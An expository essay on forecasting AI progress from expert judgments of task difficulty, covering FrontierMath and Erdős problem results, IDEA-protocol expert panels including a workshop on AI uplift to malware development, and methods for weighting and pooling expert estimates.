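FrontierMath, a benchmark run by the research organisation Epoch AI, started with problems whose writers knew the answers but hadn't published them. The writers rated each problem for background (how advanced the required knowledge is), creativity (how many hours an expert would need to find the key ideas) and execution (how many more hours working out the answer would take), and reviewers checked the ratings. Rating creativity and execution separately makes sense when the solver is a machine. A problem that needs two hours of ideas and twenty of calculation takes a person longer than one that needs fifteen hours of ideas and one of calculation, but it may be much easier for a model that can write and run programs.

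Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* describes the problems in Tiers 1 to 3 as ranging from undergraduate level to a level that suits an advanced graduate student, and those in Tier 4 as research-level.

The tiers are hard to test against AI results because a model can solve different problems from one run to the next, and because many of the problems contained errors. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that in late 2025 GPT-5 Pro solved 6 of 48 Tier 4 problems in each of two runs and 8 in total, so it solved only four of them both times. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) reports errors in 42% of the whole problem set. A problem with a wrong answer on file looks impossibly hard, because every correct solution is marked as a failure. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026), Epoch corrected or removed 128 of the 300 problems in Tiers 1 to 3 and 19 of the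 50 in Tier 4.

A newer set, FrontierMath: Open Problems, contains only problems that mathematicians have tried and failed to solve. The mathematician who contributes a problem estimates how many people have seriously attempted it and how long the person best suited to it would need to work full time for a 50% chance of solving it. In the first release, described in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath*, the estimates ranged from 2–4 to 50–100 people and from 1–4 weeks to 3–10 years. Many contributors stressed that their time estimates might be no better than noise.

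Each problem also gets one of four grades for notability, which Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* defines by who would care about a solution:

| Grade | Who would care |
|---|---|
| Moderately interesting | People on at least two independent teams have worked on it, but no large research programme makes it a priority |
| Solid result | A strong researcher in the area would be happy if their typical work were this good |
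| Major advance | The typical person in a broad field, such as number theory, would take note |
| Breakthrough | The typical mathematician in any field would want to know |

These grades measure importance, which goes with difficulty only loosely. Where two grades seemed plausible, Epoch chose the lower one.

Each problem has a single set of answers from its contributor, so nobody can calculate from the published ratings how well raters agree. The editorial board's comments in Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* suggest that agreement would be far from perfect. Bloom, one of the board's three members, writes that tastes differ widely even within the board. Another member, Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto, says he doesn't care for some of the problems but defers to the specialists.

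### Did the ratings predict what fell first?

The first open problem that an AI system solved was about hypergraphs, networks whose links can join more than two points. Epoch AI's *A Ramsey-style Problem on Hypergraphs* gives the earlier ratings by Will Brian, who contributed the problem: moderately interesting, 5 to 10 serious attempts, and one to three months for an expert to solve. Kevin Barreto and Liam Price got a solution from GPT-5.4 Pro. In the same source, Brian comments that he had wondered about the approach used in the solution, but it had seemed hard to work out.

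By the end of July 2026, AI had solved three problems in a set that had grown to 50, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). That month, David Turturean solved a problem rated "solid result", mainly with GPT-5.6 Pro. In August, a team of people working with AI solved one rated "major advance" by finding a polynomial with the symmetry group M₂₃. These three were solved in the order of their grades, but that would happen by chance one time in six.

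It can also be unclear whether humans or AI solved a problem. One of the M₂₃ authors said that it would be practically impossible to separate the human reasoning from the AI's. Epoch AI first recorded the problem as solved by humans, and a month later added a "human + AI" label for cases where AI was instrumental but not autonomous. A forecaster who orders problems by when AI will solve them needs to decide in advance whether such joint solutions count.

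Later changes to the set weaken the test further. When GPT-5.4 Pro solved the hypergraph problem, Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* noted that the plans for publishing the solution matched the contributor's earlier assessment. In July Epoch removed the problem because, in hindsight, it wasn't notable enough. That may be right for a benchmark of important problems, but if experts lower their opinion of a problem after a machine solves it, and the problem is then removed, the ratings will seem to have been right all along. A researcher testing the ratings has to use those made before the solution and include the removed problems.

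Some of the problems may also have no solution in the required form. Epoch roughly guesses that this is true of 10% to 40% of them. These problems will stay unsolved however good the solvers get, so over time they will look like the hardest on the list.

### Sixty-eight problems chosen in advance

Adamczewski and Bloom avoid this difficulty by accepting either a proof or a disproof, written in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. In August 2026 Bloom went through the 652 Erdős problems still open on his website and picked those he thought hardest and most interesting. His selection covers 65 problems, stated as 68 conjectures. He included many with no prize and left out some with large prizes, so his judgment evidently differs from Erdős's.

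Epoch gave five models one attempt at each conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two, and the other four models none. In further attempts, with larger budgets and varying set-ups, Astra solved three more:

| Problem | Result | Solved in | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 74: colouring infinite networks that are almost two-colourable | disproved | 6 of 6 attempts | $47 to $271 |
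| 126: primes that divide the sums of pairs from a set | proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1: sets of numbers whose subsets all have different sums | disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548: trees that a dense network must contain | proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571: how many links a network can have without a given pattern | proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Repeated attempts like these measure the empirical difficulty of problems that nobody had solved before. For this model, problem 74 was clearly easier than problem 571. It tried 56 of the other conjectures two to five times each without success, so their order of difficulty remains unknown.

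Problem 1 may be the oldest on the list. Erdős posed it in 1931, at 18, and later called it "perhaps my first serious problem". It concerns sets of numbers in which no two different subsets have the same sum, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8. He conjectured that in any such set of n numbers, the largest is at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Astra disproved this by showing that the largest number can be an arbitrarily small fraction of 2ⁿ.

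Erdős and his colleagues had also suspected the wrong answer to problem 74, and Bloom describes Astra's argument as elementary. An expert who believes a conjecture tends to judge how hard it is to prove. If the conjecture is false, no proof exists, and a disproof may be much easier or harder to find. So a forecaster should ask the expert how hard the question is to settle either way, and perhaps also how sure they are of the answer.

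People and AI systems together solved 17 of the 68 conjectures, a quarter of the list, in the roughly two months to 29 October 2026, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). This alone doesn't mean that Bloom overrated the problems, because he was picking the hardest of the open ones, not predicting how long they would last. His selection should be judged against the 587 open problems he passed over. If about a quarter of those (147) were also solved in the same period, his selection had no relation to difficulty, whereas a number as high as 300 would mean he chose well.

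Even that comparison would be unfair to him, because the chosen problems attracted extra effort. Epoch alone spent more than $220,000 trying to solve them. It is also hard to infer the order of the solutions from their dates, because many came out in October, when OpenAI released over 700 proofs at once.

### Attention, survival and unreported failures

Before August 2026, AI systems mostly solved Erdős problems that few people had heard of. Bloom writes that many had been forgotten until his website made them popular, and that their solutions were simple variations on known techniques. Exceptions included the famous unit distance conjecture, which an OpenAI model disproved in May. In Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), Bloom estimates that only three to five of the problems AI had solved by August were as significant and difficult as his 68.

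A calculation with invented numbers shows why obscure problems would be solved first. Suppose mathematicians work on 100 easy problems and 100 hard ones, and each year they have a 5% chance of solving each easy problem and a 1% chance of solving each hard one. After 50 years, about 8 easy problems and 60 hard ones are still open, so if a problem is still open after decades of work, that is good evidence that it is hard.

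Now suppose that nobody ever looks at half of the easy problems. Those 50 all stay open, along with about 4 of the other easy ones, so nearly half of the open problems are now easy. A machine that tries everything on the list will solve dozens of fifty-year-old problems in its first week, even if it's no better than an average mathematician. An expert ranking the problems therefore learns little from "open since 1975" unless she also knows how many people tried. Epoch asks contributors how many serious attempts have been made, but mathematicians rarely publish their failures, so contributors can only guess.

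AI companies don't usually publish their failed attempts. On 1 August 2026 OpenAI announced solutions to ten problems, each costing less than $2,000 to find. Willison (2026) pointed out that the company hadn't disclosed how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without success. Ten solutions from twelve attempts would suggest a much more capable model than ten from a thousand. The number of attempts also affects what we can infer about the unsolved problems, because one that a strong model has tried and failed to solve is probably harder than the ten, while one it never tried may not be.

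A test on a fixed list removes this uncertainty, but the success rate still depends on the solver. Adamczewski and Bloom describe an earlier program that tried all 353 Erdős statements then available in Lean and solved nine, or 2.5%. Astra solved 2.9% of Bloom's list in the benchmark run. Astra is a different and newer system, so the similar rates don't mean that the two lists are equally hard. Testing whether Bloom's choices are harder would require running the same system on both lists with the same budget.

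Some "open" problems already have solutions that the people listing them don't know about. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice president at OpenAI, claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved Erdős problems (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Bloom replied that the model had found solutions in existing papers, and that "open" on his website meant only that he didn't know of a solution. Overlooked solutions can also distort records of when problems were solved. In *Erdős problems in the AI era*, Willems tracks the share of catalogued problems with a solution, which rose from 35.5% to 47.2% by September 2026, but warns that the dates show when the database was updated. If someone finds a 1980 proof in 2026, the problem can therefore look as if it stayed unsolved until 2026, and an expert who had called it easy would get no credit for being right.

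## Expert panels with discussion: where the disagreement comes from

Each open problem in FrontierMath has ratings from a single contributor, and respondents to the AI surveys answered alone. When experts who answer alone disagree, a forecaster can see how much they disagree but not why. If experts share their reasons and then answer again, the forecaster can often tell whether they disagree about the task or just read the question differently.

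### From Delphi to the IDEA protocol

Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer described the Delphi method in 1963. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) lists its core principles as repeated rounds, anonymous feedback and controlled interaction. Between rounds, participants see the others' views without learning who holds them.

The IDEA protocol adds a discussion between the rounds. The name stands for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. Hemming, Burgman and colleagues, in *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, describe roughly these steps:

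1. The organisers recruit a varied group, ideally 10 to 20 people, and explain the purpose and the questions.
2. Each expert answers alone. For a quantity, she gives the lowest and highest plausible values, then a best guess, then how sure she is that the truth lies within her range.
3. An analyst converts all the ranges to the same confidence level and shows everyone the answers under code names.
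4. A facilitator leads a discussion of the largest differences, asking for instance what could make the true value high or low.
5. Each expert answers again, alone and anonymously.
6. The analyst combines the second answers by formula, usually a plain average.

The conversion in step 3 stretches or shrinks each side of the range in proportion. Suppose an expert's best guess for a task is 10 hours, and she is 60% sure it would take between 6 and 20. To get an 80% range, the analyst multiplies both distances from the best guess by 80/60. The lower end becomes 10 − 4 × 1.33 = 4.7 hours and the upper end 10 + 10 × 1.33 = 23.3. Experts choose their own confidence level, even though the analyst later converts it, because earlier research found that this makes them less overconfident.

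The discussion is meant to clear up ambiguous wording, bring out evidence that only some experts have, and make all of them consider how they might be wrong. It is not meant to produce consensus, because a group that has to agree may follow its most senior member, and a single agreed number hides any remaining disagreement. *A primer on expert elicitation with IDEA*, written for researchers who run trials on rare diseases, recommends showing the estimates without names so that seniority and reputation have less influence. *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020* kept scores anonymous in both rounds for much the same reason.

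### Are second estimates better than first ones?

Hemming, Burgman and colleagues give an example of a panel that estimated the density of crown-of-thorns starfish at one reef. All but one of the experts guessed 0.5 or less, but the remaining guess was so high that the average came to 10.16. After discussion, three experts changed their answers and the average fell to 0.32, compared with a true figure of 0.14.

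Discussion clearly helped here, but the median would have brought most of the same benefit, since it was at most 0.5 before anyone spoke.

In the 2018 study *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, Hemming, Walshe and colleagues had 76 people in eight groups predict measurements on the Great Barrier Reef, then scored the predictions against the actual results. Of the 58 who stayed for the second round, 44 changed at least one best guess, and 36 of those 44 became more accurate overall. Six of the eight groups also improved, though at least six would do so by chance about one time in seven. The groups' 80% ranges contained the true value 69% of the time before the discussion and 77% after it.

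When individuals changed a best guess, they typically moved closer to the truth in 67% of cases, but the groups' averages did so in only 52%. An average can get worse even when a member improves, because errors in opposite directions cancel. For example, if the truth is 10 and two experts say 6 and 14, their average is right. If the second expert moves to 12, her answer is better, but the average drops to 9.

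Averaging the experts' judgments improved accuracy more than discussion did. On the study's error score, where lower is better, the typical individual scored 0.042 in the first round, before discussion, and 0.035 in the second, after it. The typical group average scored about 0.031 in the first round and 0.027 in the second. Pooling all 58 people was no more accurate than averaging a typical group of five to nine. Neither years of experience nor self-rated expertise predicted who would be accurate.

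The reef study had no control group that answered twice without feedback or discussion, so some of the improvement may have come from answering a second time. Participants also typically changed only three of their best guesses. The Angoff panel of fitness experts gained nothing from discussion until they saw real results.

Closer agreement in the second round isn't evidence of accuracy. *The bii4africa dataset of faunal and floral population intactness estimates* used the protocol to estimate how well African species survive under different land uses. The experts' scores moved closer together for 85% of the land vertebrate estimates and 88% of the plant estimates. This could have happened because the discussion cleared up misunderstandings or because the experts adopted each other's mistakes.

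### The SaferAI workshop

SaferAI's 2025 workshop used the IDEA protocol to estimate a risk from AI, and Murray and colleagues published every expert's estimates, many with written reasons. They invited twenty security specialists. Eleven accepted, two of those couldn't attend, and two left after the first hour. Seven finished, but Murray and colleagues excluded the answers of two people who had misread the question.

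The experts considered a criminal group trying to create malicious software for an attack on a large company. Professional forecasters had earlier estimated that the group had a 25% chance of succeeding at this step without AI. The organisers then showed the experts five Cybench tasks, with first solve times from 7 to 330 minutes. For each task, the experts estimated the group's chance of success if it had a language model that could solve that task but none harder.

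The experts therefore judged how much each task reveals about a model's usefulness to criminals, which depends on the task's relevance as well as its difficulty.

The experts had 15 minutes for each task: 7.5 to read a description and write down a first estimate, 5 to discuss it in one of two groups, and 2.5 to revise. The table shows each expert's first and second estimates in per cent.

| Expert | Task 1 (7 min) | Task 2 (42 min) | Task 3 (123 min) | Task 4 (244 min) | Task 5 (330 min) |
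|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (group A) | 30 → 28 | 55 → 45 | 40 → 40 | 55 → 60 | 65 → 70 |
| 2 (group A) | 28 → 29 | 40 → 41 | none | none | none |
| 3 (group A) | 35 → 28 | 35 → 35 | 30 → 32 | 40 → 55 | 70 → 70 |
| 4 (group A) | 27 → 28 | 42 → 45 | 50 → 45 | 60 → 60 | 75 → 75 |
| 5 (group B) | 25 → 25.5 | 27 → 27 | 30 → 30 | 35 → 33 | 37 → 38 |
| 6 (group B) | 75 → 30 | 25.1 → 28 | none | none | none |
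| 7 (group B) | 25.5 → 25.5 | 30 → 28 | 30 → 30 | 32 → 33 | 38 → 38 |
| Average of second estimates, group A | 28 | 42 | 39 | 58 | 72 |
| Average of second estimates, group B | 27 | 28 | 30 | 33 | 38 |

Experts 2 and 6 are presumably the two who left early. If so, the two excluded experts don't appear at all. Either way, the estimates for the three hardest tasks come from only five people.

The experts changed 19 of their 29 estimates after discussion, but only three by ten points or more. Expert 6 made the largest change, from 75% to 30% on the first task, which accounts for most of the fall in that task's average from 35% to 28%. Expert 6 gave no reason but seems to have corrected a misreading, as with the starfish.

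### Two groups, two answers

On tasks 4 and 5, the members of each group ended within five points of each other, but the two groups' averages ended 25 points apart on task 4 and 34 points apart on task 5. Discussion widened the gap on task 4, which was 18 points in the first estimates.

Group A reasoned that many criminal groups have limited technical skills, so a model that can solve hard problems would help them a lot. Group B reasoned that competition problems are isolated puzzles, while real malware development is "messy" and involves many connected problems. Group B also thought that few people know how to use a language model effectively for such work.

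The discussions may have caused this split or only reinforced it. Before anyone spoke, the two members of group B who later finished had already given slightly lower estimates (25% and 25.5%) than everyone in group A (27% to 35%). By the first estimates on task 2, after five minutes of discussion about task 1, every member of group A was above every member of group B. If seven people were assigned to the groups at random and the groups had no influence, this separation would happen about 6% of the time.

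At least one expert said the discussion had changed what they were judging. Expert 5 wrote beside their first estimate for task 5 that they should think more about whether the problem resembles a real network and less about whether it is hard. From the second task on, the first estimates were private but no longer independent, because each group had already discussed the earlier tasks.

If a forecaster treats the five opinions on task 5 as independent, the average is 58% with a standard error of about 8 points. If each group counts as one opinion, the average is 55% with a standard error of about 17 points. The second calculation is cruder but better reflects the workshop's finding of two lines of reasoning, each with a few supporters.

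Splitting the panel was still a good decision, since the disagreement might not have shown up in a single group. Ideally, organisers who can run two groups would collect every expert's first estimates for all the tasks before either group starts talking.

### The third task and the trouble with first solve times

Task 3's first solve time is about three times task 2's, but experts 1 and 3 both found task 3 less informative. Expert 1 gave task 2 45% and task 3 40%, while expert 3 gave them 35% and 32%. Expert 4 gave both tasks 45%. Among the five experts who rated both tasks, the average fell from 36% for task 2 to 35.4% for task 3.

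Expert 1 wrote that the third task was more tedious and needed less creativity, despite its longer solve time. Expert 3 thought it challenging but of limited direct use. Expert 4 worried that the solve time was a misleading measure of difficulty. Expert 5 didn't find the task much harder than the previous one.

A lower estimate for task 3 than for task 2 makes sense only if a model that solves task 3 might fail at task 2. Otherwise, that model must be at least as useful as one that solves only task 2. Expert 1 seems to have imagined two different models, each good at one of the tasks, and wrote that the one good at task 2 could be more useful. The expert may have rejected the assumption that solve times put the tasks in the right order, or may not have realised that the question relied on it.

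There are good reasons to doubt that order. Murray and colleagues (December 2025) expect first solve times to be noisy, partly because these times measure the fastest team instead of the average one. The fastest time also depends on how many teams take part. Suppose each team independently has a 5% chance of solving a problem within half an hour. The chance that at least one does is 64% with 20 teams and over 99% with 100. The same problem would therefore tend to look easier in a larger competition.

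The workshop's experts began to doubt the solve times within minutes, but that doesn't show that the third task is easier than the second. The third task may be as hard as its solve time implies and still be a poor measure of a model's value to a criminal. The organisers would have had to ask about difficulty first and usefulness afterwards to separate the two.

### Which disagreements better wording can settle

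The written rationales and the participants' questions point to five main reasons for disagreement. For each reason, the table shows what disagreement an organiser could remove by specifying the question more precisely and what would remain.

| Reason | What the organiser can specify | What experts can still dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Solved once or reliably | The number of attempts and the success rate | Very little |
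| Tedious or hard | Whether difficulty means time taken or the share of people who fail | How much tedious work slows an AI system |
| Narrow knowledge or general skill | Which other tasks the system can solve | What success implies about tasks not on the list |
| One task or its whole class | That the system solves, say, 90% of tasks of this kind and length | Which tasks belong to the class |
| Test or real work | Who uses the system, for how long and against what defences | How much skill at test problems helps with the real job |

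Disagreement about reliability is the simplest to fix. A system that succeeds in 10% of attempts has an 88% chance of at least one success in 20 attempts, so one expert can call the task solved while another calls it out of reach. Murray and colleagues meant to ask about the hardest task that a model could *reliably* solve, but the question they gave the experts didn't include the word "reliably".

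Experts 1 and 5 disagreed about what solving task 3 would show about a model's other abilities. Expert 1 pointed out that people have written a lot about problems like this one, so solving it wouldn't mean that the model could handle other, more useful work. Expert 5 thought that a model with the detailed knowledge the task requires might have equally detailed knowledge in other areas. They agreed about what the task involves but not about how well an AI system's ability on one task predicts its ability on others, and no change in wording will settle that. Researchers might settle it by testing whether systems that solve the task also do well on other tasks.

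The two groups disagreed mainly about whether skill at tests carries over to real work. Some of that gap could come from unstated assumptions. Participants asked how strong the target's defences were, how skilled the criminals were with language models, and how much time they had. Someone who imagines beginners will expect more help from AI than someone who imagines experts. Even with these details fixed, participants could still disagree about how closely an isolated puzzle resembles a messy project. Murray and colleagues conclude that more competition problems won't resolve this, and recommend studies that directly measure how much AI helps people with the real task.

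An organiser can find out whether experts disagree about the task or only about what the question means by asking each expert to answer under both readings. Suppose one expert said 30%, assuming a single success, and another said 45%, assuming reliable success. If both then give about 30% for a single success and 45% for reliable success, they had only read the question differently. If the first gives 30% and 32%, and the second 43% and 45%, they disagree about the task itself. Because each expert has to answer twice, this is worth doing only for the questions with the widest spread of answers.

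Several rationales also show experts judging difficulty by their own ability. Expert 5 noted that they couldn't have solved task 4 in four hours. Expert 4 called the same task very impressive but admitted not understanding every stage of it. On task 5, expert 3 suspected they might be overestimating because they were weak in the programming language involved. Exam judges likewise think questions are harder when they can't answer them, and discussion may not correct this if nobody in the group knows the subject.

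### Few experts, little time and tasks in rising order

Murray and colleagues acknowledge that the panel was small and had little time to read, think and discuss. Both limits matter most for the hard tasks, where the descriptions are more technical and only five people's answers remain. People probably cannot properly assess a problem in 7.5 minutes if the fastest team took five and a half hours to solve it.

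The experts saw the tasks in order, from the shortest solve time to the longest, and some said afterwards that they had felt inclined to raise their estimate with each new task. They also knew the solve times, since several rationales mention them. An expert who knows that the next task is supposed to be harder has a reason to raise her estimate before reading the description. The rising estimates therefore don't confirm that solve times measure difficulty. If anything, the two experts who lowered their estimates on task 3 are more informative, because they did so despite the pressure to raise them.

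The starting figure of 25% may also have affected the estimates. Hemming, Burgman and colleagues advise organisers to hold back background data until the discussion, because experts tend to stay close to any number they have seen. Group B's second estimates all stayed within 13 points of the starting figure. They may reflect the group's considered view, but they may also reflect anchoring. Murray and colleagues could hardly have left the figure out, though, because the experts were estimating how much AI would change it.

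Organisers can measure order effects by giving half the experts the tasks in rising order and the other half in falling order. If the average estimate for the middle task is 45% in the first group and 35% in the second, the order affects the estimates and neither figure is safe to use alone. Giving each expert a separate random order spreads the effect over all the tasks but doesn't remove it from any one person's answers. To test whether experts would reproduce a difficulty ordering, organisers also need to hide the solve times until the experts have given their first estimates.

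### What the larger study changed

For the December study, Murray and colleagues gave nine experts far more time. The experts worked on their own schedule, wrote down their reasons, and gave a best guess, a plausible range and their confidence in that range. Superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting competitions, then led an online discussion, and the experts answered again.

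The questions were also more precise. The scenario was a ransomware attack on a small or medium-sized company, divided into ten factors such as the number of attackers, the chance of success at each step and the damage. Experts were told to assume that the system could solve the given task and every task ranked below it. This removed the ambiguity about the third task in the workshop, but it also meant that experts could not use their estimates to express disagreement with the ranking.

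Experts saw all the tasks for a factor at once instead of in sequence. They could compare the tasks before answering, but Murray and colleagues suspect that this format, too, encouraged estimates that rose steadily with the ranking. One expert gave the same estimate for every task on one factor. The expert may have been careless, or may have concluded that the factor doesn't depend on technical skill. Another gave an estimate that was a third of the starting value, apparently because they had overlooked it.

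Because the experts gave ranges, Murray and colleagues could check whether experts were less certain when their estimates were far from the group's average. The correlation between an expert's distance from the average and the width of her range was 0.38 on average, but varied from 0.08 to 0.8 between experts. They interpret a high correlation as a sign that an expert takes her colleagues' opinions into account. But a low correlation isn't necessarily a fault, since the few mathematics teachers who correctly ranked equations as harder than worded problems were far from their group's average and would have been justified in being confident.

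The experts disagreed even with clearer questions and more time, mostly about what limits criminals in practice. When estimating the number of attackers, some argued that the main barrier to joining an established gang isn't technical, since one gang had demanded a large deposit from newcomers. Others thought AI could help newcomers work without a gang. Experts who disagree about such limits can give very different estimates even when they agree on how hard a benchmark task is.

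The chance that a victim pays the ransom was one of the most disputed factors. Many of the experts found it hard to say whether a system that solves harder security problems would also negotiate better. One argument was that older systems' abilities all came from the same general training and improved together, so a system that was good at programming was also good at negotiating. Newer training concentrates on science and programming, which may have weakened the link. This repeats the workshop's dispute about narrow and general skill, but researchers could test this version by comparing how successive systems do at both kinds of task.

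## Combining difficulty judgments into a forecast

An expert panel gives the forecaster several difficulty estimates for each task, but she usually needs a single forecast, such as a date or a probability. To produce it, she has to correct the errors she can measure, combine the experts' estimates, and relate the result to data on what AI systems can do.

### Correcting judgments with seed tasks

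If the forecaster included seed tasks of known difficulty, she can compare an expert's judgments of them with the real values and fit a line. For a new task, the line predicts

D = M + r · (s / s_J) · (J − M_J)

J is the judged difficulty and D is the predicted real difficulty. M and s are the average and standard deviation of the seed tasks' real difficulties, M_J and s_J are the corresponding values for the expert's judgments of those tasks, and r is the correlation between the real and judged difficulties.

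When judged and actual difficulty are both measured in standard deviations from average, the forecaster should multiply the judged difficulty by r, the correlation between the two. If r is 0.5, the forecaster should predict that a task judged 2 standard deviations harder than average is 1 standard deviation harder. An extreme judgment is usually partly right and partly an error in the same direction, so the forecast should be closer to average than the judgment.

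Working times differ by large factors, so the line fits better on a logarithmic scale. Suppose an expert's estimates for the seed tasks average 10 hours, with a standard deviation of a factor of 4, and the measured times average 5 hours, with a standard deviation of a factor of 3. She estimates 160 hours for a new task, which is 2 standard deviations above her average (10 × 4 × 4). If r is 0.5, the prediction is 1 standard deviation above the measured average, or 15 hours. The 80% range is wide, about 4 to 51 hours, because her estimates are only weakly related to the measured times.

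The correction can also spread estimates out. Exam judges tend to place questions too close together in difficulty, as did the expert who guessed 1, 2 and 3 hours for tasks of 1, 10 and 100 hours. If the real values are three times as spread out as the judgments and r is 0.5, the slope is 1.5, so the corrected estimates are further apart than the original judgments.

Fitting a single line can't correct the order in which an expert ranks tasks. If she overrates the difficulty of one kind of task, the forecaster can fit a separate line for that kind, but this requires seed tasks of each kind. Even fitting one line requires a fair number of seed tasks. With an observed correlation of 0.5, the 95% confidence interval for the true correlation runs from −0.19 to 0.86 with 10 seed tasks, and from 0.17 to 0.73 with 30.

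Most seed tasks will also be fairly short, since someone had to finish each one to measure how long it took. A line fitted to tasks of 1 to 20 hours may be badly wrong for a 500-hour task.

### Should better experts count for more?

Forecasters can also use seed tasks to identify which experts judge well and give those experts more weight. The best-known method for this is the classical model, which the risk analyst Roger Cooke and colleagues developed in the 1980s. The usual alternative is to weight all experts equally.

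In the classical model, experts give a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile for every quantity, including some whose true values the organisers know or will soon learn. If an expert's probabilities are right, 5% of the true values should fall below her lowest figure, 45% between the lowest and the middle, 45% between the middle and the highest, and 5% above. Her statistical accuracy is the probability that an expert whose percentiles were right would miss these proportions by at least as much as she did:

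accuracy = P(χ² ≥ 2N · Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ / pᵢ))

N is the number of seed questions, the pᵢ are the four expected shares, the sᵢ are the observed shares, and χ² is a chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom.

Suppose there are ten seed tasks. The true values fall into expert A's four intervals 1, 4, 4 and 1 times, which gives an accuracy of 0.83. Expert B is overconfident. Her counts are 3, 2, 2 and 3, so six of the ten values lie outside her 90% ranges, and her accuracy is 0.0018, about 460 times lower than A's.

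The second score, information, rewards narrow ranges. Doubling the score corresponds roughly to halving the width of the 90% range (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020, *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*). An expert's weight is proportional to accuracy times information, and experts whose accuracy falls below a cutoff get no weight. The analyst chooses the cutoff that gives the combined forecast the best score. Since accuracy varies far more than information, expert B can't make up for her overconfidence with narrow ranges.

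A fair test of performance weights sets them on some questions and scores the forecast on others. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, report that performance weights beat equal weights in 32 of 33 studies when scored on the same questions used to set them. Performance weights should do well on those questions, because they favor the experts who answered them best.

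Early tests of this kind left out one question at a time. Robert Clemen found that performance weights did better than equal weights in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Lin and Cheng (2009), in *The reliability of aggregated probability judgments obtained through Cooke's classical model*, compared the two methods on 40 studies and found no significant difference.

Colson and Cooke object that leaving out one question biases the test. Suppose one expert thinks a coin lands heads 80% of the time, another thinks 20%, and the record contains equal numbers of heads and tails. If the weights depend on how well each expert's probability fits the record, the experts get equal weight and the combined forecast is a 50% chance of heads. If one tail is left out, the first expert gets four times the weight of the second, and the combined forecast gives the missing tail only a 32% chance.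 The same happens to a head that is left out, because the weights always favor the expert who thought the missing result less likely.

This objection is sound, although the case of two confident experts with opposite errors shows the bias at its worst. Tests that hold back more questions favour performance weights. When Colson and Cooke set the weights on 80% of each study's questions and scored the forecasts on the rest, performance weights did better in 26 of 33 studies. Cooke and colleagues later extended this to 49 studies, and performance weights did better in 42.

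The score that decided these wins, accuracy multiplied by information, also sets the performance weights. On accuracy alone, equal weights did better out of sample, averaging 0.54 compared with 0.43 for performance weights, where a perfectly accurate expert would average 0.5. Performance weights won because their ranges were much narrower. The accuracy test was also weak, since a study with ten seed questions has only two left for scoring.

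The weights can be unstable too. In an ice-sheet study with 20 experts and 16 seed questions, Cooke and colleagues recalculated the weights for all 560 ways of leaving out three questions. Eight experts received weight at least once, and for seven of them the weight ranged from 0 to 100%.

Cooke and colleagues have better evidence that experts differ in skill. They shuffled the answers to each question among a panel's members 1,000 times. If differences in accuracy were only luck, a panel's real average accuracy should exceed 95% of the shuffled averages in two or three of the 49 studies, but it did so in 20.

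An expert who does well on some questions tends to do well on others in the same session. That doesn't show that someone who judges two-hour tasks well will also judge two-month tasks well.

The accuracy score also doesn't measure how well an expert ranks tasks by difficulty. An expert who gives every task the same wide range can score well, while one who ranks the tasks perfectly but gives ranges that are too narrow may get almost no weight. Forecasters who care about the ranking should score it separately.

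Hanea and Nane call the method fairly demanding in *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model*. Equal weights are probably better when there are fewer than ten seed tasks, or when the seed tasks are unlike the ones in the forecast.

### Two ways to pool probabilities

Suppose one expert puts the chance that an AI system will solve a task within two years at 1%, and another puts it at 60%. Linear pooling takes the average, which is 30.5%.

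Logarithmic pooling multiplies the experts' probabilities for each outcome, after raising each to the power of that expert's weight, and then rescales the results so that they add up to 100%. With two equally weighted experts, this means taking square roots:

- solved: √(0.01 × 0.60) = 0.077
- not solved: √(0.99 × 0.40) = 0.629
- pooled chance: 0.077 / (0.077 + 0.629) = 11%

The rules differ most when one expert is nearly certain. If the two experts had said 30% and 50%, both rules would have given about 40%.

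Logarithmic pooling makes sense if an expert who says 1% has a good reason, such as knowing that the task requires data nobody has. Most of that information would be lost in linear pooling, which is a plain average. But if she is overconfident, logarithmic pooling lets her estimate dominate the forecast. If she says 0%, the pooled chance is 0% whatever everyone else thinks. Because so many experts are overconfident, linear pooling is the safer default.

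The choice matters even more when experts give ranges. Cooke and colleagues describe two experts whose 90% ranges are 0 to 1 and 10 to 11. Averaging the ends of the ranges gives 5 to 6, which neither expert thinks likely. If both experts' beliefs follow bell curves, logarithmic pooling gives the same result. Linear pooling averages the probabilities, so it puts about half of the probability near each expert's range. Colson and Cooke report that averaging percentiles produced ranges so overconfident that a standard test rejected them in 18 of 33 studies.

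Asking experts for ranges helps even if the forecaster wants only a best guess. A panel of 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 ground beef samples had tested positive for salmonella. The correct answer was 200. The average of the experts' middle estimates was 533, but the median of their pooled distributions was close to 200, because a few very high guesses have little effect on a median.

Over 570 such questions, Cooke and colleagues found that averaging the experts' middle estimates typically gave an error 1.46 times as large as pooling their distributions with equal weights and taking the median. The error from averaging was 1.65 times as large as the error with performance weights, though they seem to have set those weights using the same questions. Most of the gain therefore came from pooling distributions, which requires no seed tasks.

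### Why a large panel can still be wrong

Averaging removes errors that differ between experts but keeps the ones they share. If each expert's error has a standard deviation of σ, and any two experts' errors have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the average of n judgments is

σ² · (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

The variance of the average is the sum of n variances of σ² and n(n − 1) covariances of ρσ², divided by n². As the panel grows, the variances' contribution, σ²/n, shrinks toward zero, and the covariances' contribution, ρσ²(n − 1)/n, approaches ρσ².

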